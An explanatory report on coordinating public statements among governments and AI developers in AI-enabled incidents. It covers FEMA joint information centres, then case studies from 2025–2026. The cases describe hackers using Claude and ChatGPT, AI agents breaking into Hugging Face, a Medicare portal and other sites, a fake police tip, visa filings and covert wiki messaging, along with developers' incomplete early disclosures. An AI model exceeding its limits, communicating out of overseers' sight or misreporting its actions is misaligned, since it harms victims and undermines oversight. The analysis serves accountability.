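# Joint Public Communication by Governments and AI Developers in Large AI-Enabled Cyber or Biological Incidents

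## What is a joint information centre, and which AI incidents would need one?

A joint information centre is a place, physical or online, where the press officers of every organisation responding to an emergency work together on what to tell the public. Emergency managers in the United States open them after hurricanes, oil spills and disease outbreaks, because the mayor, the health department and the company that owns the pipeline each know part of what happened and will each talk to reporters. Large cyberattacks and outbreaks in which an AI system played a part raise the same problem, but some of the facts are also held by competing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

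A case from Mexico illustrates the difficulty. On 25 February 2026, Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, announced that it had raised $61 million. The same day, it announced that an unknown intruder had broken into several Mexican public bodies, including Monterrey's water utility. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026) that Gambit believed the intruder had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find weaknesses and write attack code, had turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, and had taken 150 gigabytes of data.

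Mexico's tax authority replied that it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had found none in recent months. The state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. The Monterrey utility said it had detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025. That may well be true, but according to Gambit, the activity began only in December. Anthropic said it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI said its tools had refused to help.

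In May a second security firm, Dragos, reported that the intruder had also tried to get from the utility's office network into its operational technology, the equipment that runs the pumps and valves. The attempt failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. If it had succeeded, people in Monterrey would have wanted to know whether the water was safe to drink, and they would have heard from two security vendors, a utility that had noticed nothing, several agencies that disagreed about who had lost what, and two San Francisco companies, each describing its own product.

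### The centre and the command it serves

The working definitions come from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *National Incident Management System Basic Guidance for Public Information Officers* (2020). A public information officer advises the head of a response on public messages, checks the facts behind them and handles their release. The joint information system consists of the procedures, contacts and tools that connect these officers, such as a phone list and an agreed order of sign-off. It exists whether or not anyone has opened a joint information centre, which is the room or video call where the officers work together. FEMA allows for a centre at the scene, a virtual one for officers who cannot travel, a small satellite that supports a main centre, an area centre that covers several incidents, and a national one.

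A large emergency seldom has one person in charge. Under unified command, several organisations with legal responsibility direct a single response together, without a single commander. According to FEMA's *Unified Command*, they manage the incident through jointly approved objectives, and each agency keeps its own authority and accountability. The unified command picks one lead public information officer and must approve what the public information officers draft before they release it.

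FEMA's motto for the centre is "Many voices, one message". Member organisations stay independent, and each controls information about its own programmes and policies. This rule is harmless for a fire department, but an AI developer's information about its own programmes could include the record of what an attacker asked its model to do. Read literally, the rule would let a company take part in the centre and withhold that record, even though it is what the public most wants to know.

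### Where the arrangement came from

The command structure grew out of problems with information during the southern California wildfires of 1970. Over 13 days in September and October, 17 major fires burned half a million acres, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people. Chase (1980), in *FIRESCOPE*, a US Forest Service report, judged that the federal, state and local fire services had cooperated well. But they lacked a central source of accurate, current facts about the fires across the region, and they used different words for the same things. Congress paid for research, and in 1972 seven agencies began to design a common system under the name FIRESCOPE. One of its two parts was the Incident Command System, a standard organisation and vocabulary for any emergency that involves more than one agency.

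Agreement came slowly. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the partners settled on common terms and procedures in 1976, and California's forestry department formally adopted the system in 1980. Chase admitted that full consensus had "remained an elusive goal" and that the agencies had agreed only to the basic concepts. These were seven public bodies that all fought fires and did not compete for customers, and the memory of 16 deaths gave them a strong reason to agree. Their experience suggests that rival AI companies would struggle to settle such things in the week of an emergency.

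National adoption took longer still. President George W. Bush ordered a single national system in 2003, in *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5*, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the National Incident Management System the following year. *The History of FIRESCOPE in California*, published by the state's emergency office, Cal OES, describes FIRESCOPE as the model for the national system.

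### Four activities that people confuse

Discussions of AI incidents often conflate several kinds of communication. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to distinguish them. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* is the source of the first three rows below. The paper's categories do not include communication with the public, so the fourth row follows FEMA's guidance.

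| Activity | When | Who informs whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously | Developers, researchers and governments inform one another | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | A company notifies an authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | From the moment someone identifies the incident | Internal teams and affected parties, as the case requires | Containment and repair |
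| Public communication | Before, during and after the incident | Responders, victims and companies inform residents, customers and the press | Letting people protect themselves and understand what happened |

A company can meet its duty to the authority by filing a report on time, and can run an excellent technical response, without telling the public anything. The Forum's list of outsiders who might join a technical response includes lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, but not press officers.

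The Forum's members already share information with each other, but a joint public account of an incident would need a separate agreement. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they receive only for purposes in nine categories, which range from threat detection to safety research and do not include public statements. If Anthropic learned through this channel that an attacker had also used a Google model, it would seem to have no permission to say so at a press conference. The restriction is sensible because companies would share much less if they expected the information to become public.

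### How AI comes into an incident, and who holds the evidence

At a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026, NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon proposed separating incidents in which an AI system is attacked from incidents in which its use or malfunction harms others (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). To decide who should speak, it helps to split the second group again by whether a person directed the AI.

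**A person misuses a model.** Raunak and Cihon's examples include a state that runs cyber operations through multiple accounts with an AI provider, and a criminal who uses a model to help create a bioweapon. The developer holds the prompts, replies and account details for as long as it keeps them, and the victim holds its own network logs. In the biological case, hospitals and public health laboratories would have the patients and samples. The conversation linking them to an AI model would be on the developer's servers or a suspect's computer. Outsiders sometimes find such evidence, as Gambit did when it found long Claude conversations about the Mexican intrusions in publicly available material. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on his own hardware, no company has a log of the conversations.

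**An agent acts uninstructed.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies defined a control incident, in short, as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The operator, often the developer itself during training and testing, holds nearly the whole record of what the agent did, while an outside victim sees only the part that involved its own systems. The operator also has the most to lose from disclosing that record.

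**The AI system is the target.** In these incidents, somebody steals a model, corrupts its training data or plants hidden instructions in material it will read (prompt injection). The evidence may be split among the developer, the cloud company that hosts the model and the business that built a product on it. Participants in the NIST workshop stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across these vendors and access to useful evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

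Some incidents don't fit neatly under one label. If an attacker's hidden text makes an AI agent attack a third company, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the headline "the AI went rogue" would be wrong, though nobody could know that without the logs. The Monterrey case is hard to label for another reason. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports Dragos's finding that the attackers had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, and that Claude itself identified a gateway to the water system as a potentially critical target. This is still misuse, since a person was running the campaign. But a reporter would certainly ask whose idea it was to target the water system, and I doubt that people could tell from any of the three labels.

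### Why these incidents are harder to explain than a storm or a spill

Anyone can photograph a flood, and aircraft can map an oil slick, but the developer's logs may be the only way to establish whether a model helped an attacker, and how much. Public agencies can report that pumps have stopped, but they depend on the developer to investigate the AI's role honestly. They also cannot easily check its findings by repeating the event. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop raised this problem, since AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions.

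An incident may also involve several companies' models, in which case no single developer can see all of it. Dragos called Claude the "primary technical executor" in Monterrey and said OpenAI's models had analytical roles. According to Gambit's figures for the wider campaign, reported in TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands, while a custom program sent stolen server data through OpenAI's service and got back 2,597 intelligence reports on 305 servers. These figures come from one security vendor. OpenAI said the attacker had carried out the campaign with "non-OpenAI models" and had used GPT-4.1 in parallel to analyse and summarise what he took. That description is defensible, but a competitor of Anthropic would also have reason to choose it.

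The AI's role can also stay uncertain for weeks. In February OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its usage policies. Dragos published on 6 May, ten weeks later, and OpenAI then made its statement about GPT-4.1. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI did not count the summarising as a breach of policy, and the company did describe such analysis as "inherently dual use". Still, a reader of the February statement alone would have concluded that OpenAI's models had done nothing for the attacker.

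### Which incidents would need a centre

Under FEMA's criteria, leaders may open a joint information centre when an incident involves several agencies. A national centre may be necessary when federal agencies are coordinating a response that they expect to last weeks or months, or when the incident covers a large area. AI involvement alone is therefore not a reason to open one. The theft of a model that causes no harm outside the company, or an agent that gets around its restrictions in a test environment without touching anyone else's systems, calls for a report to the authorities and probably a company statement.

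The attacks on US water systems in August 2026 come much closer to needing a joint centre. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers altered the water pressure in some towns and that officials issued precautionary boil-water advisories. Federal agencies warned that the attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of industrial controller, and ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) adds that the scripts were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The case for a joint centre is strong, even though the disruption was limited, because the attacks involved several towns, state and federal agencies, and possibly a foreign attacker. The case for including an AI developer is weaker, because residents needed to know whether to boil their water and no AI company could have told them. Sabin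 also named no model behind the scripts, and the experts she interviewed thought that AI had cut the time and skill the attackers needed without changing how they got in.

A developer is hard to leave out when its records could affect what people should do next, for example by showing whether the same attacker has prepared other targets or which pathogen a suspect asked about. The Mexican thefts are an intermediate case. No one lost their water supply, so a physical centre would have been excessive. But a standing joint information system, with contact details already shared among the agencies, the utility and the two developers, would have let them compare information before they answered the press.

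## How does a joint information centre produce a public statement?

A public statement usually starts with something one person at the scene has seen or measured. Public information officers must check this information, agree on wording with the other organisations and get the head of the response to approve the statement before releasing it. FEMA describes this work as a cycle of gathering, verifying, coordinating and disseminating information, because each release prompts new questions and brings in new reports. FEMA also advises officers to agree on roles before an emergency and write them into their emergency operations plans.

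### Opening and staffing the centre

The head of the response normally decides whether to open a joint information centre, on the advice of the public information officer. The leaders of an emergency operations centre, where officials from several agencies gather to support the crews at the scene, may also open one. Local rules vary. Under the definitions in the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Joint Information System (JIS), Joint Information Center (JIC)*, the public information officer may open the centre, which becomes the central point of contact for all news media.

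The lead officer attends planning meetings and prepares officials for press briefings. Other officers collect facts from the scene, write releases, answer reporters and the public, watch the news and social media, and arrange interviews. In a small emergency one person may do all of this. For larger ones, FEMA wants the lead officer to have helpers on call, drawn from other agencies or trained volunteers, who already know how a centre works.

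Much of the preparation is clerical. FEMA tells officers to review their contact lists every six months and to keep reporters' after-hours numbers. It also recommends a "go-kit" that holds laptops, letterhead, release templates, pre-written messages and contracts with translators, sign language interpreters and printers. Without these contracts, having to find a translator at night can delay a statement even when approval is quick.

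A centre may also send someone to the scene. For chemical incidents, FEMA points to the National Response Team's *Joint Information Center Model* (2013), which it describes as usable for any hazard. The team is a group of federal agencies that plans for oil and chemical releases. The *Model* notes that anyone photographing or filming near the hazard may need protective equipment or a safety certificate for work with hazardous substances. The county's press officer may therefore have to rely on pictures and descriptions from the hazardous-materials crew.

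### One room or several, and the federal layer above

FEMA prefers a joint information centre to have a single location but accepts virtual centres and multiple sites, according to the archived answers of its NIMS Resource Center. Officers who share a room can check a claim by asking the colleague at the next desk. Officers in a virtual centre have to phone or message each other, and they must agree on the tools beforehand.

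An emergency that covers a wide area may require several centres. The primary centre controls any satellite centres. A national centre, with staff from many federal departments, should be integrated with the state and local centres. FEMA leaves the staff of these centres to decide which centre has the final authority to release a statement. This should be settled before an emergency, because each centre will have a senior official who expects to have that authority.

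The federal government organises its part under Emergency Support Function 15, External Affairs, which it can activate for any domestic incident that needs a coordinated federal response. Local, state, tribal and federal authorities share responsibility for informing the public, according to FEMA's *Emergency Support Function #15* (2020), so activation does not transfer that responsibility to the federal government. Federal staff ask the affected governments what they need and can supply people, satellite trucks and media equipment. They also coordinate information about federal aid, the federal response, protective measures and effects outside the affected area, according to FEMA.

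FEMA's *Emergency Support Function 15 Standard Operating Procedures* (2025) describes the chain of command. The director is the Department of Homeland Security's assistant secretary for public affairs or, if another agency leads, that agency's most senior career communications official. If the president appoints another lead agency, it may choose a director under its own authority. Below the director, an operations director carries out the communications plan, and an external affairs officer runs the fieldwork.

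Conference lines connect these levels. One serves federal agencies and communicators in the worst-affected places; officials typically use it once a day but can keep it open around the clock. Another connects federal and state communicators, and a third serves companies that run critical infrastructure. An AI developer would have no obvious place on the third line unless officials already counted it among those companies. The federal procedures rest on the National Response Framework, which applies only to domestic incidents, so it would not have covered the Monterrey intrusion even though the two AI companies with the records were American.

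### From a report to a draft

The best source of information for a statement is usually the command at the scene, which records its information in situation reports and in the incident action plan, the responders' written plan for what to do next. Staff in the emergency operations centre know about shelters, medical care and other help. Information officers also collect questions from residents, elected officials and reporters. If forty people ask whether the tap water is safe, the next release should address that question, even if the commander would prefer to discuss the repair crews.

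Officers verify official reports by standard checks or by comparing notes with one another. FEMA sets out three steps for checking claims on social media. An officer first asks whether the claim is plausible, timely and original, then looks at who made it, since a resident's post needs more checking than one from a verified source. Finally, the officer considers how the claim could affect the response, so that a dangerous rumour gets attention early.

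Drafting should begin only after the assessment. FEMA warns that many communicators skip that step, which leads to major mistakes when they guess wrong about what the audience needs. The draft should use plain language and tell people what to do in the message itself, because they may not click on a link. FEMA also recommends testing messages on members of the public before release. There is no time for that in the first hour of a chemical leak, so the advice makes most sense for the pre-written messages in the go-kit.

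### Who approves it

The incident commander approves releases in collaboration with the lead public information officer. Under unified command, several officials may have to agree on the same wording. The lead officer also advises them on any limits, such as having to withhold information by law or for the safety of the response.

FEMA's guidance says the approval process should be streamlined and "should not interfere with the on-time release of accurate information", but sets no time limit. More usefully, it earlier tells the officer at the scene to establish which kinds of information staff may release without approval and which need it. For example, the commander could agree in advance that staff may repeat the location of a shelter or the time of the next briefing without waiting for approval.

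### Separate voices

Under FEMA's rules, organisations in a joint information centre "retain their independence". They "can issue public information materials" about their own policies, procedures, programmes and capabilities, but should coordinate these with the centre. People often think the centre has one spokesperson and everyone else keeps quiet, partly because one FEMA passage describes public information officers from different agencies as "speaking with one voice". That passage is about officers keeping their messages consistent.

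Under the federal procedures, the external affairs officer may choose a primary spokesperson, since a familiar face helps public confidence and makes the message more consistent. But the choice "does not preclude" the official in charge of the federal response, or the external affairs leadership, from speaking.

A fire department can therefore describe its own crews, and a company can describe its own plant. The command decides whether residents may go home, and a company that announced this alone would be exceeding its remit. Organisations will disagree about some cases. For example, a company's safety record is about its own programme, but if the record bears on whether a second tank is likely to fail, it also concerns everyone in the neighbourhood. FEMA's guidance uses the word "should" for the duty to coordinate and sets no penalty for an organisation that ignores it.

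### One sentence about an ammonia leak

Following a single fact through the process shows the delays most clearly. Suppose ammonia starts to leak from a refrigerated warehouse at 14:00, and a hazardous-materials crew shuts a valve at 14:20. The county wants to announce, "The leak at the Mill Road warehouse stopped at 14:20." The times below are invented, but the sequence follows the procedure described above.

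| Step | Who does it | Work (minutes) | Waiting (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the fact | Crew leader, to an information officer at the scene | 3 | 5 |
| Check it | Officer in the centre, with the plant engineer, who looks at whether the tank's level has stopped falling | 6 | 6 |
| Draft the sentence | Writer in the centre | 5 | 0 |
| Review it in turn | Fire department, health department, company | 9 | 36 |
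| Approve it | Fire chief and county health officer, with the lead information officer | 2 | 20 |
| Release it | Centre staff | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **28** | **67** |

The sentence comes out at 15:55, 95 minutes after the crew closed the valve. Nobody has been lazy, but waiting for reviewers and approvers takes up 56 of those minutes, and reaching the crew leader and the engineer takes another 11. Each reviewer needs three minutes to read the draft but takes 12 minutes to get to it, and the fire chief and health officer are in a planning meeting when it arrives.

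The centre could send the draft to all three reviewers at once. If each still replied after 15 minutes, the review would take 15 minutes instead of 45, and the sentence would be released at 15:25. If the chief and the health officer also each left a deputy in the centre who could approve routine statements, the 20-minute wait would disappear and the release would move to 15:05. The work would still take 28 minutes. The check would be the last step to cut, because only it could reveal that the crew had closed the wrong valve.

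Adding reviewers slows even a simultaneous review, because the draft has to wait for the slowest reviewer. If each organisation has a 90% chance of answering within 15 minutes, independently of the others, three will all answer in time about 73% of the time (0.9³), five 59% and ten 35%. The rule that organisations control their own information can reduce this delay if a centre reads it narrowly. The fire department and the company know about the valve, so they should confirm the sentence. The health department needs a copy but has no particular reason to be able to block it.

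The engineer's check works because the crew does not control the tank's gauge. A centre may have no similarly independent way to check what an AI model did, and faster approval would not solve that problem.

### Holding statements and fixed updates

The county should immediately warn people to stay indoors, through phone alerts and broadcasts, rather than wait until 15:05 or 15:55. FEMA tells those responsible to take all necessary steps to alert the public when lives depend on it. The information officer then works with the warning staff to repeat the instruction.

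The centre can follow at 14:15 with a holding statement: "Ammonia is leaking from the Mill Road warehouse. If you live within half a mile, stay indoors and close your windows. We do not yet know how much has escaped. We will give the next update at 14:45." The commander can approve this wording months earlier, with blanks for the substance, place and distance, so that on the day he only has to check what staff have filled in.

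Promising a time also reduces waiting inside the centre. The fire chief knows a draft will come at about 14:40 and can step out of his meeting for it. Reporters have less reason to phone every five minutes. At 14:45 the centre can report that the crew says it has closed the valve and that engineers are checking the tank. This is 70 minutes before the confirmed sentence would have appeared under the slow procedure, and it is accurate as long as it keeps the words "the crew says".

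A fixed schedule can also cause delay. If the next update is due at 15:15 and the confirmed sentence is ready at 15:05, a cautious official may hold it for ten minutes. That does little harm if the sentence is about a valve, but it would be indefensible if the sentence told people to evacuate. Staff should treat each scheduled time as a deadline for the next update.

### Rumours, corrections and closing down

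After the release, officers watch how people react. FEMA suggests that they do this several times a day, and that their reports cover who is talking, about what, how much, and why it matters to the incident response. It tells them to put the date and time on each report and leave out usernames and profile pictures. Software can count the posts, but FEMA cautions that it cannot replace human analysis.

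FEMA advises officers to ignore people who only want to provoke, point others to useful information, and answer common questions with a general post. It also tells agencies to put information on social media only if it is also available on a government site. A resident who sees a screenshot of an "official" evacuation order can then check it there.

FEMA says much more about correcting other people's errors than about correcting the centre's own. A centre that releases early reports will sometimes get one wrong. FEMA requires public information officers at the scene to keep an activity log, which can help them trace who supplied the incorrect information and who checked it, if the entries are detailed enough. It would be sensible to publish the correction wherever the original appeared, with the times of both, since people may have acted on the first version.

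The incident commander or unified command decides when to close the centre, after consulting the lead information officer and the other section chiefs. The information officers issue a final release, tell reporters and local officials whom to contact afterwards, and give casebooks to the organisations that will take further questions. Those questions could continue for a long time in an AI-enabled incident. Dragos's report on Monterrey appeared ten weeks after the first announcement, by which time most centres would have closed, so the casebook would need to name someone responsible for new findings about the AI's role.

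### Where the procedure breaks down

FEMA requires officers to take part in an after-action review, which records strengths, weaknesses and a plan for correcting them. Some reviews are not public. For example, the website LLIS.gov published *Emergency Public Information*, a lesson on coordinating joint information centres taken from the report on TOPOFF 3, a full-scale emergency exercise. LLIS.gov had permission to extract individual lessons, but the Department of Homeland Security had not cleared the full report for release at the time, so outsiders could not compare the lessons with it. It is therefore hard to know how often centres fail, and the remedies in the manuals are better evidence of which problems worry FEMA than of which solutions work.

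Slow approval is one of those worries. FEMA's main remedies are a streamlined process and a list of items that need no approval, but both depend on commanders who are willing to delegate. A fire chief may delegate approval of shelter addresses, but is less likely to do the same for a statement about the cause of the leak, because lawyers will read it later.

Partners may also be missing from the centre. FEMA recommends training with them, keeping their numbers current and letting them join remotely, but these measures depend on knowing beforehand which partners will matter. A county can list its hospitals and chemical plants, but before an attack it would have little reason to list the company whose AI model an intruder used. After the COVID-19 pandemic and other national responses, FEMA revised its federal procedures and added annexes on tribal affairs, language services and community engagement.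 These should help reach audiences that official messages used to miss, but they do little to bring in an unexpected company.

Political leaders have their own audiences and press staff, and may hold a briefing while the centre is still checking its facts. FEMA expects senior officials to provide spokespeople, and expects information officers to prepare them. Washington State goes further by making the governor's communications director the state's emergency public information officer, under the plan of the Washington Military Department, which coordinates the external affairs function. This makes it less likely that the governor and the emergency managers will contradict each other by accident, but it also gives someone who works for an elected politician a formal role in what the public hears, including when the facts embarrass the governor.

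## Who told the public, and when, in the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In the main AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, the developer, the victim and the government made no joint announcements. The news came first from the developer in some cases, and in others from a hacked company, a prime minister, a police department or a newspaper. Five dates for each case help show whether this did any damage: when the event happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the victim, a government and the public each heard about it.

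### Spies and thieves who used a model

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-backed spies had used Claude Code in mid-September against about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. According to Lebanon24's *أول هجوم ناجح بالذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيل.. جواسيس صينيون يخترقون مؤسسات كبرى*, an Arabic summary of coverage by The Register, Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with law enforcement. The summary has no dates for these notices and no quotes from victims. Anthropic was the source for the link to China and for the claim that this was the first documented case of its kind. It also published unflattering details, such as that Claude had invented credentials and exaggerated its findings.

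About two months passed before the public heard. That seems acceptable if Anthropic told the victims promptly, since they were the ones who could act on it. An earlier report, from August 2025, described a criminal who used Claude to extort 17 organisations.

The public learned of the 2026 campaign against South Korean financial firms less directly. Axios reported findings by CrowdStrike, a US security company, and NDTV summarised the Axios report. A hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, including Chinese models, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, with reported breaches at two banks. He also reportedly asked Claude Code where he could sell the data. NDTV's article gives no dates for the breaches and includes no comment on them from the banks, the Korean authorities or Anthropic. The banks may well have written to their customers earlier. But the only public account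 of the AI's role came from a security vendor, as was true at first of the Mexican thefts.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company did not know which model was behind it. The disclosure advised users to replace their access tokens, gave an address for questions and said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It was close to the holding statement an emergency centre would issue, although it set no time for the next update.

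According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible for the attack when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings and traced the attack to OpenAI's agents that same day.

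OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' role in the incident on 21 July, in a post whose headline described the company as partnering with Hugging Face to address it. The post quoted Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also posted a statement, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem to which OpenAI had contributed, and OpenAI released a seven-point update alongside it (Fortune, 2026).

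None of the other cases came this close to joint publication, and the companies seem to have done so without a prior agreement. They had good reasons to cooperate, since Hugging Face had the evidence of what the agents had done on its servers and OpenAI gave it access to restricted models to strengthen its defences. A victim receiving such help has little reason to contradict the developer, so Delangue's praise is weak evidence that OpenAI's account was complete.

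The statement of 21 July later needed corrections and additions. It attributed the attack partly to a "pre-release model". The day before, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Readers could easily have confused the two incidents or concluded that the model behind the attack was about to be released. On 28 July OpenAI explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

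The July statement also said, accurately but incompletely, that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report added that on 27 June a tool had raised an alert about related activity, that responders had advised that the test did not need to stop, and that on 5 July staff had found signs of a serious compromise. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. It conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

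During the five weeks between the first statement and the full report, journalists and state attorneys general sought more information. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions at a round table, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to the company, citing a Reuters story in which sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. OpenAI's own dates confirm the delay. After the full report and another by outside reviewers had appeared, Rep. Casar's office (2026) said in a letter of 2 September that OpenAI's answers were insufficient because it had not released the logs.

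### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. It was still 18 June in San Francisco, and many accounts use that date. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs.

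On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI described a vulnerability that a model had found and used, said there was no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and offered a briefing. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact "low", told Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

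By then officials were worrying about who would speak first. An employee in the minister's office had read that OpenAI was disclosing six other incidents and had promised to publish those that were ready within six business days. On 18 September the employee asked whether the Medicare breach was one of them. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, said he would seek a commitment that OpenAI would publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The next day another member of the minister's staff suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

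Prime Minister Anthony Albanese eventually told the public about the breach around 23 September. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) had reported officials' account by the 24th. OpenAI then apologised publicly, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported on the 29th. The government and OpenAI broadly agreed about what data the agent had taken but differed on how much the incident mattered, and the government's own position was inconsistent. The ministerial briefing of 18 September called the breach low impact with no regulatory implications, but the chair of the parliamentary committee on AI, a member of the governing party, later described the incident as "utterly unacceptable".

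That committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. He opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Asked about the delay, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He explained the choice of inbox by saying that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so had wanted to contact their "technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Security researchers report flaws to one another this way, and it would have been appropriate for an ordinary software bug.

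Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had confirmed access to non-public or public data on at least five federal and state government sites in Australia, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about agents that acted outside their instructions. Anthropic testified at the same hearing that it had searched its records and found no Australian cases.

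### Anthropic's own reviews

OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) records that the company tried to notify the organisations on 27 July but could reach only two, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic published the report on 30 July.

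Anthropic's account of the facts held up better than its interpretation of them. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In its September follow-up, Anthropic identified two alignment problems in the same incidents. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it pursued its task recklessly. The company rated these problems as more serious than similar behaviour it had reported before. It also remained unclear whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen unusual traffic before 23 July. Rep. Casar's office asked about this and complained that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed it.

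In late September the company's wider search found less serious cases. On 18 July a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) in PJ Media, an opinion outlet that attributes the dates to the police. Models had also submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications through a public form. The State Department said that Anthropic had reported these on Thursday 8 October, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

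Nearly all the parties made public statements the next day. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the Philadelphia police issued a press release in the morning, before Anthropic published its report. The New York Times reported the visa applications, and a State Department spokesman confirmed them. Anthropic's report did not name the outside organisations, at the request of some of them. The White House's new AI task force then issued a warning to the whole industry that described "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, while Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The State Department's account was closer to Anthropic's, since the department had processed none of the applications.

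Readers had to piece these statements together themselves, and they made mistakes. Anthropic had described a model that could not open a practice version of a government form and so filled in the real one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, assumed this was the origin of the visa applications. That may be right, but PJ Media pointed out that Anthropic had not said which agency received the form. PJ Media dated 19 of the applications to August 2025, but MeriTalk (2026), relying on The New York Times, put all 20 between May and August 2026.

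### Incidents that journalists brought out

OpenAI agents also used a German wiki as a message board in the spring of 2026. The company acknowledged this on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). By then OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). In its acknowledgement, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such events. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) called the incident a hack of "Wikipedia in Germany", although Reuters had described a communally edited German site.

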